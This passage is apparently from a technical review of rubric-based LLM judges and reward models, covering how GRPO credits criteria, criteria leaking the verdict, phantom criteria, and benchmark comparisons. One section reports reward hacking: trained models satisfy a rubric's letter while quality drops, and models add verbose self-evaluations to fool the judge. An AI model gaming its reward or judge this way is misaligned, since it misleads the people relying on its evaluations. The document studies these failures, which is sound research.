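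Xu and colleagues defend this order by analysing how much the training signal fluctuates. If $\pi(r)$ is again the probability of rubric $r$ and $p(r)$ the judge's accuracy with it, the variance of the writer's gradient estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[p(r)(1-p(r))\,\lVert\nabla \log \pi(r)\rVert^2\right] + \mathrm{Var}_r\left[p(r)\,\nabla \log \pi(r)\right]$$

The first part of the variance is noise from the judge. If the judge is right half the time with a given rubric, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, and the writer's reward is largely luck. If the judge is right 90% of the time, $p(1-p)$ falls to 0.09. The second part comes from sampling different rubrics. It disappears from the judge's own training because the researchers write one rubric for each pair and reuse it.

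They then prove that the writer's gradient varies more than the judge's, assuming it is not too small relative to the judge's. This is a reason to expect the writer to be harder to train, but whether training the judge first gives a better system has to be tested by experiment.

The full system averaged 74.8% on the same ten scores, or 76.2% with a majority vote over five judgments, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM. The average fell to 72.4% when the writer was trained first and to 72.6% when the judge received no reward for format. Xu and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge gives the writer a cleaner signal and that the format reward improves adherence to the rubric.

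Both losses come mostly from the precise instruction-following score in RewardBench 2, which fell from 41.9% to 24.4% in one case and 25.6% in the other. Across the other nine scores, the average losses were 0.8 and 0.6 points. The instruction-following score is also unstable. The OpenRubrics paper reports 8.1% and the Rubric-ARM paper reports 21.9% for baselines that are both described as a prompted Qwen3-8B that writes a rubric and then judges.

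Neither ablation removes the rubric or replaces it with a different one. No version applies reinforcement learning to the judge alone, so the 4.7-point gain over Rubric-RM could come from better rubrics, a better judge or both. The whole system works well, but the results don't show how much the writer contributes.

Other evidence is more favourable to the design. Reversing the order of the two answers changed Rubric-ARM's accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 4.6 for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. Relying on a rubric that is the same in either order could explain the smaller change, but so could the shuffling of answers during training. A model trained with Rubric-ARM's verdicts as rewards averaged 55.4 on tests of instruction following and chat, compared with 52.3 with RM-R1's verdicts and 46.8 before training.

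Separation also saves computation, as DeepSeek's team had expected, because one stored rubric can serve every answer to a prompt.

### Scoring each criterion on its own

Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM separate the author from the judge but let the judge choose the verdict. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) focuses on the other safeguard, building the reward from the credit for each criterion. For criteria that need interpretation, a language model writes its reasoning and gives a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1. In one setting where the prompt includes an image, the judge receives the prompt's text, the answer, the criterion and a written reference for that criterion, but not the image. It can then check the answer against the reference without interpreting the image.

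The method normalises the scores for each criterion within a group of answers before combining them, because some measures barely separate good answers from bad ones. Under edit-distance similarity, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, a transcription with one mistake and a transcription with ten can both score above 0.9. A criterion with such a narrow range has little influence on a weighted sum, even if its weight is large. Stretching scores of 0.99 and 0.91 to 1 and 0 restores the criterion's influence.

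If every answer in the group fails an essential criterion, stretching could give the least bad one full credit, so the method has to guard against this. The example also shows that a criterion's influence on the reward depends on both its weight and how much the answers' scores on it differ, even when a program does the arithmetic.

### One impression behind every score

Computing the total with a formula doesn't stop a judge that favors an answer from crediting it on every criterion. In the blue-sky example, if the judge credits answer B on all four, B gets a reward of 1 whatever the weights are.

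Assessing each criterion in a separate run, as Gunjal and colleagues did, removes one source of this effect, because the judge can't see the scores it has already given. This takes more compute, and not everyone does it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, uses a single run of the judge to assess all the criteria. Separate runs may not remove the effect entirely, since the judge reads the same answer each time and the answer's general appeal may inflate every score.

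*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related failure, "Vacuous Credit", in which the judge marks a criterion as met although the required information or action is missing. Suppose a third answer to the blue-sky question says only that light does something special in the air. If the answer is otherwise as plain as A and the judge accepts this as an explanation of scattering, it also scores 0.90. GRPO would then reinforce both answers equally. Over many groups, the model could learn to write generic statements where the rubric requires specific facts.

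A judge can also apply a correct criterion strictly but get the facts wrong. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks about the file-storage software Nextcloud and wants exactly two paragraphs containing the keywords "cloud storage" and "open-source". Answer A complies, and answer B leaves out "open-source". Rubric-RM's rubric lists both requirements, but the judge miscounts A's paragraphs as three, decides that A fails the gatekeeper rule, and wrongly picks B. Rubric-ARM judged this case correctly.

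### Criteria that bind and are wrong

Even perfect scoring doesn't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Partial credit can go to answers that are confidently wrong. In one example, an answer earns 0.34 for simple words and a vivid image, although its explanation is false. Criteria can also take a request too literally. If a user writes "improve my Spanish", a literal rubric might reward lists of beginner vocabulary even if the user's Spanish is already good. Training on that rubric would teach the model to ignore context in general. The proposed remedy is for rubric authors to restate what the user wants, and why, before they write any criteria.

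In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud and colleagues compare a model trained on rubric scores with its base model. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the base model's. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises the finding as models learning to satisfy the letter of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers declines. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models added verbose evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

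This is a serious objection to the idea that binding criteria are enough, because the rubric did constrain the verdict here. When judges with and without a rubric disagree, the rubric must be changing some verdicts. But a model in training learns to produce whatever the rubric rewards and neglects what it leaves out. A rubric that ranks two ordinary answers well enough may be a poor target for a model that has had thousands of attempts to satisfy it.

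The judges without a rubric might be wrong, as they often were on RubricBench's difficult pairs, and their preference for the base model could partly reflect a bias toward a more familiar style. But experts wrote RubricBench's rubrics, and its answers did not come from a model trained against those rubrics. Its results show that a good rubric can correct a judge, though a model could still learn to exploit a weaker rubric.

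Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step. This should make any one criterion harder to exploit, but it cannot reward a quality that the full rubric doesn't cover.

The same limit applies to how *Rubric Dropout* measures the problem. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the model's answers on new prompts. One measure is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. This can expose vacuous credit and other lenient scoring. But it would stay at zero if both judges correctly marked every criterion as met, even if the rubric left out the most important one.

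## What a reward on the verdict alone teaches the criteria

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write their own criteria and verdicts, but reinforcement learning rewards them only for the verdict, so it can teach them about criteria only through the verdict. Optimists expect this to make the criteria sharper, while sceptics expect it to make them generic. Part of the answer can be worked out from the arithmetic of GRPO, and several measurements of trained judges add to it.

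### How credit reaches the criteria

Suppose a judge assesses one training question many times. Let $\pi(P)$ be the probability that it writes the list of criteria $P$, and $q(P)$ the probability that its verdict is right after writing $P$. Its accuracy on the question, $\bar q$, is the average of $q(P)$ over all lists, weighted by $\pi(P)$.

An output with list $P$ earns +1 with probability $q(P)$ and −1 otherwise, so it earns $2q(P) - 1$ on average. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from this. For a group of $G$ outputs, the expected difference $A$ is

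$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid P] = 2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{G}\right)\left(q(P) - \bar q\right)$$

The factor $1 - 1/G$ appears because the group's average includes the output's own reward. With DeepSeek's groups of four, the result is $1.5\,(q(P) - \bar q)$. On average, training therefore makes a list more probable only if the verdicts that follow it are right more often than usual for that question.

In the earlier example of three right verdicts and one wrong, the wrong output's criteria get −1.73 even if they were the best of the four and the mistake was in the critique. That value includes GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of a list's average value over many groups but not its sign. An output's value depends on its list only through whether the verdict was right, so the average is still proportional to $q(P) - \bar q$. For a judge that is right 75% of the time,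 the division changes the factor from 1.5 to about 1.6.

### Three cases on the blue-sky question

The table applies the formula to invented numbers. Answer A is correct, and answer B contains the false claim that the sky reflects the sea. The last column is the expected difference for groups of four, before the division.

| Case | List of criteria | Share of outputs | Verdict right | Average push |
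|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful standards | Correct explanation, with a check of the physics | 20% | 90% | +0.36 |
| | Clarity, tone and engagement | 80% | 60% | −0.09 |
| No effect | Correct explanation, with a check of the physics | 20% | 70% | 0 |
| | Clarity, tone and engagement | 80% | 70% | 0 |
| Leaked verdict | Does not mention the sea | 30% | 98% | +0.39 |
| | Compares the sky to something in nature | 10% | 5% | −1.00 |
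| | Correctness, simple words and brevity | 60% | 70% | −0.03 |

The first case follows Xu and colleagues' argument that training favours the more accurate list. The push towards the specific list shrinks as that list becomes more common, falling to about +0.05 once it appears in 90% of outputs and overall accuracy is 87%. The list also gets credit for any effect it has on the text that follows. If mentioning physics improves accuracy only by making the judge write a longer critique, the push is the same.

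If the criteria have no effect on the verdict, training doesn't change them on average, but individual groups still shift them at random. A judge that is right 70% of the time produces both right and wrong verdicts in about three quarters of its groups of four, and luck decides which lists of criteria become more likely. The KL penalty counters this drift, so the criteria should look much as they did before reinforcement learning, with some random changes. Kawabata and Sugawara found near-zero shifts, which suggests that this case may be common, although their rubrics were added to criteria that the judge was already writing.

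In the leaked case, the criterion about the sea gets the largest push in the table because a judge that writes it has already settled on A. A sound criterion with the same accuracy would get the same push. But the leak gives the judge no new knowledge. If the judge can't tell which answer is right, its leaked criteria will sometimes favor the right answer and sometimes the wrong one. Training suppresses the wrong criteria on the training questions. On new questions, the judge does better only if its initial judgments have improved, and its criteria then merely reflect those judgments.

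The reward therefore favors criteria that make the verdict more accurate, however they do so. It doesn't favor generic criteria in particular, but it discourages them only where a different list leads to more accurate verdicts.

### Hints and the KL penalty at DeepSeek

Some critiques in DeepSeek-GRM's hinted fine-tuning data took shortcuts, much as in the leaked case. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek treat these shortcuts as a reason to use reinforcement learning, where the judge gets no hint. This removes the easiest shortcut, because the judge has to identify the better answer itself. But when it can do so without careful analysis, a perfunctory critique earns the same +1 as a thorough one. The reward can therefore correct a perfunctory style learned in fine-tuning only on questions where that style causes mistakes.

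Liu and colleagues' experiments with the KL penalty are harder to interpret. When the coefficient was too small, the judge tended to collapse on the Chat section of RewardBench and the harmlessness part of RMB, and it became biased towards some other domains. If the criteria had no effect on the verdict, a weak penalty would let their wording drift, but that drift couldn't reduce accuracy, so something else must have changed too. The judge may have learned a habit that worked on the training pairs but failed on these subsets. Liu and colleagues report where the judge collapsed but not whether its principles changed as well.

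GRPO can also become unstable because it divides by the standard deviation. *RubricRM* (2026) describes a judge for generated and edited images that writes its own rubrics. Late in training, its average reward collapsed and its outputs became much longer, but training stayed stable when the researchers filtered out groups with a low standard deviation. The instability probably arose because dividing by a number close to zero turns trivial differences in reward into large updates. DeepSeek's rewards can't cause it this way, because any group of four that contains both +1 and −1 has a standard deviation of at least 0.87.

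### Criteria before and after training

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Its system, ReVeR, has a rubric writer and a judge, both built on Qwen3.5-4B. The writer sees only the prompt. It marks each criterion as a hard rule, which the judge scores 0 or 1, or as a principle, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The answer that meets more hard rules wins, and principles only break ties.

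Liu and Wang first trained the writer to imitate a stronger model's rubrics, then trained it with GRPO on 7,118 preference pairs, keeping the judge fixed. The reward was 1 if the rubric led the judge to score the preferred answer strictly higher, and 0 otherwise. They compared the writer's rubrics from before and after GRPO on two parts of RubricBench, the benchmark with human-written rubrics.

| Measure | Chat, before | Chat, after | Instruction following, before | Instruction following, after |
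|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria per rubric | 4.65 | 5.00 | 5.60 | 5.47 |
| Hard rules, share of criteria | 48.2% | 37.8% | 66.1% | 52.5% |
| Ties | 3.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 52.7% | 52.3% | 61.0% | 62.1% |

After GRPO, the rubrics were more generic, while accuracy had hardly changed. On chat prompts, the share of criteria containing "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%, and the share containing "organized" rose from 1.2% to 3.9%. "Explicitly" fell from 4.8% to 1.6%. The criteria also had less wording in common with the prompt. In hard rules, 27.6% of the content words also occurred in the prompt before GRPO, and 24.1% did afterwards. In principles, the share dropped from 10.0% to 7.7%. Fewer criteria matched those experts had written for the same prompts, and some of the lost ones were plain requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish.

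The new criteria weren't shorter, and many looked more detailed. The share of principles containing an example, introduced by "e.g." or "such as", rose from 39% to 62%. For the prompt "how to drink water", the trained writer's criteria called for actionable steps and gave posture, swallowing rhythm and breath control as examples. Examples like these make a criterion look specific without adding a requirement that an answer could clearly fail.

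Average accuracy across eleven benchmark scores rose by only one point, from 68.1% to 69.1%. The principles also separated good answers from bad ones less sharply after GRPO, with preferred answers scoring 15.9 points higher on them than rejected answers, down from 18.7.

Generic criteria probably spread because the reward counts a tie as a wrong verdict, which makes a random guess better than a tie. If a list of hard rules leaves two answers tied on 30% of questions and gives the right verdict on 75% of the others, its overall accuracy is 52.5%. Adding a vague principle that breaks the ties at random raises accuracy to 67.5%. On chat prompts after GRPO, the verdicts that principles decided were right 49.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for those that hard rules decided.

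DeepSeek-GRM's reward also counts a tie as a mistake, so its judge has the same incentive to score the answers differently. But the judge gives overall scores from 1 to 10, so it can break a tie by writing 8 and 7 instead of 8 and 8, without changing its principles. The reward should therefore affect its scores more than its principles.

Training on many questions adds another pressure towards generic wording, which the toy cases leave out because it arises only across questions. In ReVeR's GRPO stage, each training prompt came up once, with five sampled rubrics. A criterion that fits only one prompt is therefore rewarded or penalized at most a few times, and may never be useful again. A phrase such as "accurate and well organized" fits thousands of prompts, so even a tiny advantage can add up. This is a plausible explanation for the change in vocabulary, but Liu and Wang did not test it.

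ReVeR's results may overstate how far DeepSeek-GRM's principles drifted. Liu and Wang used a KL coefficient of 0.001, compared with DeepSeek's 0.08, so their writer could change more. They also trained each model only once. Because the writer never saw the answers, the experiment does not test whether verdict-only training encourages leaked criteria.

### The judge's reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that read both answers and list their reasons before giving a verdict. Their measure, "rationale consistency", is the share of a human annotator's reasons that the judge also gives. GPT-5 split the annotators' written explanations into separate points, and another model matched these one to one with the judge's reasons, so one broad reason couldn't count more than once.

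In one example, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, within 100 characters. The human prefers answer B, partly because answer A never names the product and exceeds the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also choose B. The reasons from o3 match three of the human's four, while those from o3-mini match none and include praise for B's emoji. A reward based only on the verdict would be the same for both models.

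When Wang and colleagues trained judges with GRPO on the verdict alone, rationale consistency declined. Multiplying the verdict reward by a reward for matching the human reasons raised consistency from 25% to 37%. The resulting judge also beat verdict-only training by three points on RM-Bench and seven on JudgeBench. The better reasons probably contributed to the more accurate verdicts, but rewarding the verdict alone did not produce such reasons. This is consistent with GRPO, which can only reinforce lists of criteria that the judge already writes. Consistency is an imperfect measure because a judge gets no credit for a sound reason that the annotator didn't mention. It also reflects the critique more than the criteria.

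In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the choice of criteria its own training signal. In 102 judgments by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the passages that name and define criteria make up 16.7% of the tokens. Hong and colleagues run a second copy of the judge that also receives the annotator's short explanation of the preference, and train the judge to match that copy's probabilities for each token. On a story-writing task, the judge gave "Originality" an 83% probability of being the next criterion, while the copy, given an explanation that emphasised verifiable facts, shifted towards "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

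Judges trained this way scored two to nine points higher than verdict-only judges on subjective categories, where the choice of standards matters most. On objective categories, verdict-only training remained competitive. This fits the view that a reward on the verdict is better at teaching a judge to apply an obvious standard than to choose one. The explanations reveal which answer won, and that information leaks into the copy's criteria. The judge never sees the explanations, but it may learn to guess the winner earlier as well as to choose better standards.

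### Diversity and repetition

Hong and colleagues also argue that verdict-only training narrows the range of criteria a judge explores, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's choices more predictable. *EvoRubric* (2026) measured a related decline in a different setting, where rubrics evolve while they are used to train a model to answer questions. Three annotators examined the rubrics for 20 medical prompts. Between the first and fourth rounds of training, the share of entries they judged valid, distinct and absent from the original rubrics fell from 89.2% to 75.2% with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 91.6% to 76.3% with a 14-billion-parameter one. The share could fall because a growing pool collects near-duplicates, even if no useful criteria disappear.

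Repetition across prompts is easier to measure. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) compares the words in each medical rubric with those in rubrics for other cases, and divides the number of different words by the total number of words. This ratio was 0.107 for a generator with retrieved material and 0.070 for one without, which suggests that the generator without it reused more stock phrases. The same calculation would work on a judge's criteria before and after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues report how DeepSeek-GRM's output length changed during that stage, but give no comparable figures for the specificity or diversity of its principles.

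## Whether criteria should be written before or after seeing the answers

Reinforcement learning made ReVeR's rubric writer produce more generic criteria, which rarely separate two close answers. Models can write more specific criteria if they read the answers first, as in DeepSeek-GRM and C2. The criteria can then target the real difference between the answers, but a judge that already favours one answer can also write criteria that support it.

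Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe without dairy, and one answer is a curry made with ghee. A judge that has seen only the request might write the criterion "contains no dairy" and then overlook the ghee. After reading the answer, it could write "contains no dairy, including clarified butter such as ghee". This criterion still follows from the request, and it catches the mistake.

Suppose the judge prefers A because of its lively introduction. It could give 40% of the weight to "makes the dish sound appealing". If it had preferred B, it could have written "gets straight to the ingredients" instead. Both criteria sound reasonable, but neither follows from the request. The judge's preference can also shape the list when every criterion is fair. The judge can list the dairy rule and leave out the number of portions if it leans towards B, or do the reverse if it leans towards A. A reader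 who checked each criterion would find nothing wrong, because the bias lies in what the list omits.

As with DeepSeek's filtered principles and C2's quality ratings, accuracy alone can't distinguish useful criteria from leaked ones.

### Criteria from the contrast between two answers

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CDRRM* that a good rubric should start from the difference between the answers. They found that most examples in existing rubric datasets had at least seven criteria, many of them redundant. When they deleted a few criteria at random from the training rubrics and retrained the judge, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points.

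Their method uses a large model, Qwen3-235B, to diagnose each answer separately. The model picks the relevant dimensions, such as factual accuracy or format, and marks the answer pass or fail on each. It must support each finding with evidence from the answer and link it to a requirement in the instruction. It then reads both diagnoses and writes a rubric, a short list of rules for telling the answers apart. The researchers keep the rubric only if a judge using it picks the answer labelled as better. They trained a small model on 3,000 of these rubrics to generate new ones. The trained generator reads the question and both answers and writes a rubric, which another model applies.

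The instructions partly guard against leakage. Rules may not contain names or numbers from the answers unless the task requires them, and the model must not assume from any label that one answer is better. But the output template has an "expected winner" field already filled in as A, and the model must explain any case where its rubric predicts a different winner. If A was always the answer labelled as better, the template effectively gave the model the label.

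The researchers compared three versions of the system, all based on Qwen3-8B. The judge in the last row had no fine-tuning. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Rubrics without the diagnosis step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| CDRRM | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

CDRRM's average is also well above the 79.0% that Liu and colleagues report for the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM. The diagnosis step makes the rubrics more useful to the judge. But the generator learned to write rules that the answer labelled as better satisfies and the other breaks, which is close to learning to judge. The judge may only need to check which answer breaks the rules. None of the three versions has a generator that sees only the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain depends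 on seeing the answers.

The published examples include criteria that are usefully specific and criteria that probably leak information from the answers. In one example, a user asks for a C++ function with the odd name "int_to_mini_romank", and the wrong answer drops the final "k". A judge without a rubric mistook the correct name for a typo. CDRRM's rubric requires the exact name, a requirement that follows directly from the instruction.

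In another example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website, and the worse answer has many headings and breaks off mid-sentence. One rule requires a complete summary. This is a fair standard for any answer, but a writer that hadn't seen the broken sentence would probably not think of it. Another rule forbids headings and bullet points that the user didn't request. The user never ruled them out, and executive summaries often have them, so the rule seems to generalise an objection to one answer. Both rules favour the answer labelled as better, so the filter would have kept either.

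In one geometry example, the user asks for the radius of four equal circles around a circle of radius 1, and the rubric contains the solution, 1 + √2. The judge then only has to compare each answer with that solution. The rubric would be the same whether the generator solved the problem itself or copied the solution from the answer it preferred, which would be leakage.

### Criteria from sample answers

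A rubric writer can also read sample answers to the prompt instead of the ones the judge will assess. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, takes this approach. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four sample answers, and a model proposes criteria from the prompt and these samples. If more than two of the eight samples meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones, on the grounds that a criterion most answers meet can't be used to tell them apart. On JudgeBench, this increased the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

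The method drops redundant criteria and any that favour answers by a weak model, Llama3-8B, over those by GPT-4o. This filter needs no human labels, but it relies on the stronger model's answer being better. Shen and colleagues recommend switching it off where people might prefer caution or brevity.

The judge checks each criterion separately, and a program adds up the weights of those that the answer meets. The researchers derive an upper bound on the probability of a wrong verdict. In the simplest case, with $m$ equally weighted criteria, it is

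$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{m\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how strongly each criterion favours the better answer on average, $\sigma$ is the size of its random error, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. If the errors are independent, 20 criteria count as 20. If the correlation is 0.3, they count as only about three independent criteria, and if it is 0.9, as barely more than one.

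This also shows why a long list of criteria from a biased judge offers little reassurance. If the judge has already decided that answer B is better and writes 20 criteria to suit it, those criteria will tend to be right or wrong together. The method gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree, but no weighting can supply independent evidence that the list lacks.

The researchers tested the method on 350 JudgeBench pairs and about 10,200 human preferences from PPE. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. All figures are accuracies in percent.

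| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| From the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Full method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Both judges were 10 to 16 points less accurate with rubrics written from the prompt alone than with no rubric. Ties may explain part of the drop, because two answers often meet the same generic criteria and the method prefers an answer only if its total is strictly higher. Writing the rubrics with sample answers recovered most of the loss, but these simple rubrics beat no rubric in only one of the four columns. The rest of the improvement came from breaking up, filtering and weighting the criteria.

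The rubric writer hadn't read the two answers being judged, so it couldn't tailor its criteria to a preference between them. This makes the results better evidence than CDRRM's that specific criteria are useful. But sample answers can also give the rubric writer the solution. With GPT-4o as the rubric writer, the full method scored 72.4% on JudgeBench when all the samples came from Gemini and 62.3% when they all came from GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o benefits from seeing a different style of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro finds it more often, so the rubric partly gives the judge the correct answer.

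The 6.6-point gain on PPE is harder to explain this way, because PPE's human preferences come from ordinary chats, where there is often no single solution to pass on. This gain is the strongest evidence here that seeing the answers leads to better criteria.

Shen and colleagues warn that when criteria are drawn from sample answers, breaking them down too far can produce criteria that track quirks of the samples, such as their style. They limit this by removing near-duplicates and stopping after 15 rejected proposals, but neither step checks that a criterion follows from the request.

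The rubrics also served as training rewards, so they had to be written before the model in training had produced the answers they would grade. This training raised Qwen3-4B's score on BiGGen Bench, a set of open-ended tasks with separate criteria for each prompt, from 77.9% to 82.8%. Training with simple rubrics written from the prompt and sample answers raised it only to 79.2%.

### Criteria from the task alone

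Liu and Wang, who built ReVeR, object to writing criteria from answers because comparing two answers reveals only their differences and hides any requirement that both meet or both miss. Suppose a prompt asks for a recipe for six guests and both answers serve four. A rubric writer looking for contrasts might never mention the number of guests, and the rubric would then fail to credit a third answer that serves six. They add that a model trained on such rubrics may omit the same kinds of requirements even if it later sees only the prompt. This would apply to OpenRubrics, whose training rubrics came from a model that had read the answers and the labels.

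ReVeR generated its training rubrics with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which saw only the instruction. The model was told to include only criteria that follow from the instruction or the type of task, that quite different good answers could meet, and that would still be useful for new answers. It was also told to leave out the correct solution unless the instruction supplied it. The same model then judged the two answers separately. ReVeR used the preference label only to decide which examples to keep, so the label affected which rubrics were selected but not their wording. This filter kept 30,310 of 41,388 pairs.

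Criteria written from the task alone can be specific. For example, one RubricBench question asks about savings on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. ReVeR's rubric accepts an answer that either asks for the missing information or states its assumptions, and it requires any calculation to be correct. The worse answer assumes 3% a year and arrives at about 336,961, but the correct figure at that rate is about 291,272. The rubric catches this mistake although its writer never saw the answer. Rubric-ARM's writer also sees only the prompt, but its rubric requires the answer to multiply an annual amount, which the user never mentioned, by the number of years.

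ReVeR's higher average accuracy (69.1% against 66.3% for Rubric-ARM) does not isolate the effect of where the criteria came from, because its judge can run short programs, for example to count words or letters.

### Fidelity before and after reinforcement learning

Liu and Wang also compared the rubrics with the expert-written ones in RubricBench, without running a judge, on 419 chat prompts and 123 instruction-following prompts. Each system wrote three rubrics per prompt, and a model decided which criteria had the same meaning as an expert's. Recall is the share of expert criteria that the rubric covers. Precision is the share of the rubric's criteria that match an expert's, and F1 combines the two.

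| Rubric writer | Chat: recall | Chat: precision | Chat: F1 | Instructions: recall | Instructions: precision | Instructions: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 28.9 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 43.8 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
| Rubric-ARM | 25.3 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 41.0 | 31.9 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR before GRPO | 31.1 | 37.5 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR after GRPO | 27.4 | 29.3 | 27.0 | 39.2 | 39.0 | 38.1 |

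Before GRPO, ReVeR's rubrics were closest to the experts' on all six measures. Liu and Wang credit this to deriving criteria from the task instead of from contrasts between answers. That may be right, but ReVeR also had a different teacher and base model, and its writer's prompt included examples from RubricBench. The researchers excluded those examples from the test, but they could still have taught the writer how the benchmark's experts phrase their criteria.

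The comparison before and after GRPO avoids these problems because only the training changed. All six measures fell, with F1 dropping 5.1 points on chat and 8.2 on instruction following. Verdict accuracy hardly changed, so a benchmark that checks only verdicts would not have shown the decline.

Precision fell on chat mostly because principles matched the experts' criteria less often than before, and on instruction following mainly because the writer replaced hard rules with principles. The first criterion in a chat rubric matched an expert's about as often after GRPO (45.3%) as before (46.9%), but the match rate for the fourth fell from 33.2% to 18.8%. The writer still began with the main point and then filled the rest of the list with less relevant criteria. Its reasoning before each rubric also became less than half as long.

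How much it matters that a rubric matches expert criteria depends on the task. On instruction following, ReVeR after GRPO was right on 37.0% of pairs when its rubric covered no expert criteria, 63.6% when it covered two, and 72.0% when it covered three. On chat, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% regardless of how many it covered. On the 100 chat prompts where F1 fell most, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 60.7%, while on the 39 instruction-following prompts where F1 fell most, it dropped from 59.8% to 55.6%. These last two changes amount to only two or three prompts each, but they fit the idea that matching expert criteria matters most when a user has stated explicit requirements.

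The matching also seems inconsistent in places. For the prompt "how to drink water", the experts want a clear step-by-step structure. The matching model accepted a criterion from before GRPO requiring an "organized, coherent manner that makes it easy to follow", but rejected a nearly identical one from after GRPO requiring an answer "sufficiently clear and organized to be followed without prior specialized knowledge". Part of the measured erosion may therefore come from wording, though this is less likely for the lost hard rules, such as writing entirely in Spanish.

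Hiding the answers from the writer therefore kept favouritism out of the criteria but didn't stop GRPO from eroding them, because the preferences still reached the writer through the reward. The erosion didn't clearly make the rubrics less useful for training other models. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.9 on tests of instruction following and chat. Training it on ReVeR's scores with DPO raised the average to 57.9 using rubrics from before the writer's GRPO training and 57.4 using those from after. Training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO instead gave 56.6 and 57.4, respectively.

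### Requirements that the task never stated

A judge that assesses a single piece of work can also write criteria to suit it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in early versions of Microsoft Research's Universal Verifier, which reads the actions and screenshots of an AI agent using a web browser and decides whether the agent did what the user wanted. One call to a language model both wrote the rubric and scored it. With the agent's work in view, the model wrote lenient criteria that the agent could meet, or criteria that described what the agent had done instead of what the task required. The researchers fixed this by writing the rubric from the task alone and scoring it in a later step.

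The researchers directly observed criteria being shaped to fit a verdict, but they report this as a lesson from development, without measuring the effect of the separation alone. They estimate that better rubric design accounted for about half of the verifier's total improvement in agreement with people, but this estimate covers several changes at once.

Separating the steps doesn't guarantee that the criteria come from the task. Rosset and colleagues found that language models often add "phantom criteria", requirements that the user never stated. One user wanted a live music event from Eventbrite and songs by its artists on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and Spotify links, so an agent that had done everything the user asked could still fail. Rubric-ARM's invented annual amount is the same kind of mistake. Rosset and colleagues now instruct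 the rubric writer to include only what the task needs.

On 140 agent runs with human labels, the finished verifier wrongly accepted 1% of failures, while two existing verifiers, WebJudge and WebVoyager, accepted 22% and 45%. Its agreement with people about whether the task succeeded was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.44 and 0.31 for the existing verifiers. Since the verifier also handles screenshots differently, we can't tell from these figures how much the early rubric contributes. On a second set of 106 runs, the annotators saw the verifier's own unscored rubric, so a phantom criterion could have misled them and the verifier in the same way.

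The verifier can write some conditional criteria in advance. If a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, it writes a criterion for each case and counts only the one that applies. Other criteria have to be written after the agent has acted, because some problems are too unusual to anticipate. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. The verifier looks for unrequested actions like this in a separate pass and adds criteria for them. These criteria can only lower the agent's score, so the verifier can't use them to raise the score of a run it already favours.

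## How to test whether criteria constrain a verdict

A judge may ignore a criterion when it picks a score, even if the criterion is specific, follows from the request and leaks nothing about the answers. Researchers can check for this by comparing the score with the text before it, or by changing the text and seeing whether the score changes. DeepSeek's paper includes five complete DeepSeek-GRM outputs, enough to try the first check by hand.

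### The judgments that DeepSeek printed

Liu and colleagues print the weights and scores but never add up the weights, so the sums below are not theirs.

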